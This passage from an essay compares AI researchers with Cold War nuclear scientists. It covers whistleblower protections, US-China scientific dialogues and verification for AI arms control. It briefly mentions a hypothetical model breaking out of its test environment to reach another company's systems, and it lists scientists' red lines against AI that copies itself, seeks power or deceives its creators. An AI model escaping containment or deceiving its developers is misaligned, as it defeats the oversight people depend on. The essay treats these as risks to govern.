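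The July 1945 poll of Chicago scientists was vague, since "military demonstration" could mean almost anything. The scientists were more effective that autumn, when they asked Congress to reject a particular bill. AI researchers have not yet united behind anything as specific. Even if they do, agreement may not be enough. All eight members of Oppenheimer's committee who met in 1949 opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but they were overruled.

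### The price of speaking out

A physicist who lost his security clearance in the early 1950s lost access to a whole field, because the government funded almost all weapons research and kept it secret. Oppenheimer's hearing showed that officials could hold even confidential advice against a scientist years later. An AI researcher who falls out with one company can join another, or a university or nonprofit. General warnings have also become safe for researchers to sign, since both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July statement.

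Revealing what a particular company has done is riskier. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

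Most American whistleblower laws for private employees protect people who report illegal conduct. These laws are little help to AI researchers, because much of what they fear is legal. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model might break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, and had told a government agency.

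California's AI law covers warnings about danger only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. He introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to hurry his bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

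Such a law would do more for outside scrutiny than another open letter would. Jacob Coxon could warn the public only about the race in general. Someone who had seen a company compromise safety to beat a competitor would have more important evidence and more to lose by publishing it.

### Talking to the other side

Atomic scientists held the first Pugwash conference in 1957, eight years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Chinese and Western AI scientists began meeting much earlier in their race. Participants in the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS) include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four meetings up to 2025.

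| Meeting | What the scientists called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines against AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators |
| Venice, September 2024 | Developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the red lines; independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety evaluations before release, including outside ones; red lines; research on AI that is safe by design |

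These scientists have agreed on much more detail than the July statement contains. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* gives the Venice text, which also suggests that countries could refuse market access to developers who do not meet common standards. But none of the statements is binding on companies or governments. Companies in both countries are now working towards AI that improves itself, which participants at the Beijing meeting wanted to rule out unless humans controlled the process.

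Informal talks can prepare the way for official ones. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say that meetings held by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua since 2019 helped prepare a government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The US and Chinese governments agreed to new talks on AI safety in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Some Chinese scientists also have access to their country's top leaders. *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about losing control of self-improving AI.

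Politics could still narrow these contacts. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, refused papers from certain Chinese scholars in 2026 because of American sanctions, and that several Chinese scientific societies then snubbed it. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's call for pacing as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, so Chinese readers had some reason for suspicion. They might be more receptive to the same message from Yao or Hinton, who do not run a company competing with Chinese ones.

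### Should AI researchers do the technical work of arms control?

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that AI researchers should help lead arms control research on military AI. Nuclear weapons inspectors could rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check, such as the neutrons coming from a warhead. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI model will behave dangerously, so the people who understand the models have to develop one and work out which parts of a system inspectors could see.

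The nuclear record supports the argument that scientists have to do this technical work. It made agreements possible once governments were interested, but it seldom created that interest. Without seismology, diplomats in 1958 could not have discussed how many control posts a test ban needed. Yet both superpowers went on testing underground for two decades after seismologists had learned to monitor such tests. The neutron detector for Soviet missiles served a treaty that Gorbachev and Reagan already wanted.

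Scientists need political instructions, which James Fisk's team at Geneva never got. Officials would have to tell AI researchers designing a compliance check how much undetected cheating is acceptable. Many of those researchers work for companies that the check would cover, and the seismologists of 1959 all sided with their own countries, so independent researchers would have to take part from the beginning.

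Fujimoto and Benz themselves raise the serious objection that compliance is hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system, because many laboratories and companies do research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Military AI may be even harder to check. They reply, correctly, that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, but this does not make inspection easier.

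Another proposal is to limit computing power only for military AI, to avoid burdening the rest of the economy. This would miss most of the present race, because companies train the most capable models for general use and armed forces can adapt them later. The confidence-building measures that Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney proposed in 2020 would be an easier step. Countries would tell each other more about their military AI without first agreeing on limits.

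Researchers can start on some of this before governments reach any agreement. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua, Dong asks scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to jointly work out how outsiders could check a system without seeing trade secrets or the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Even American companies have found smaller steps difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's publicly available models.
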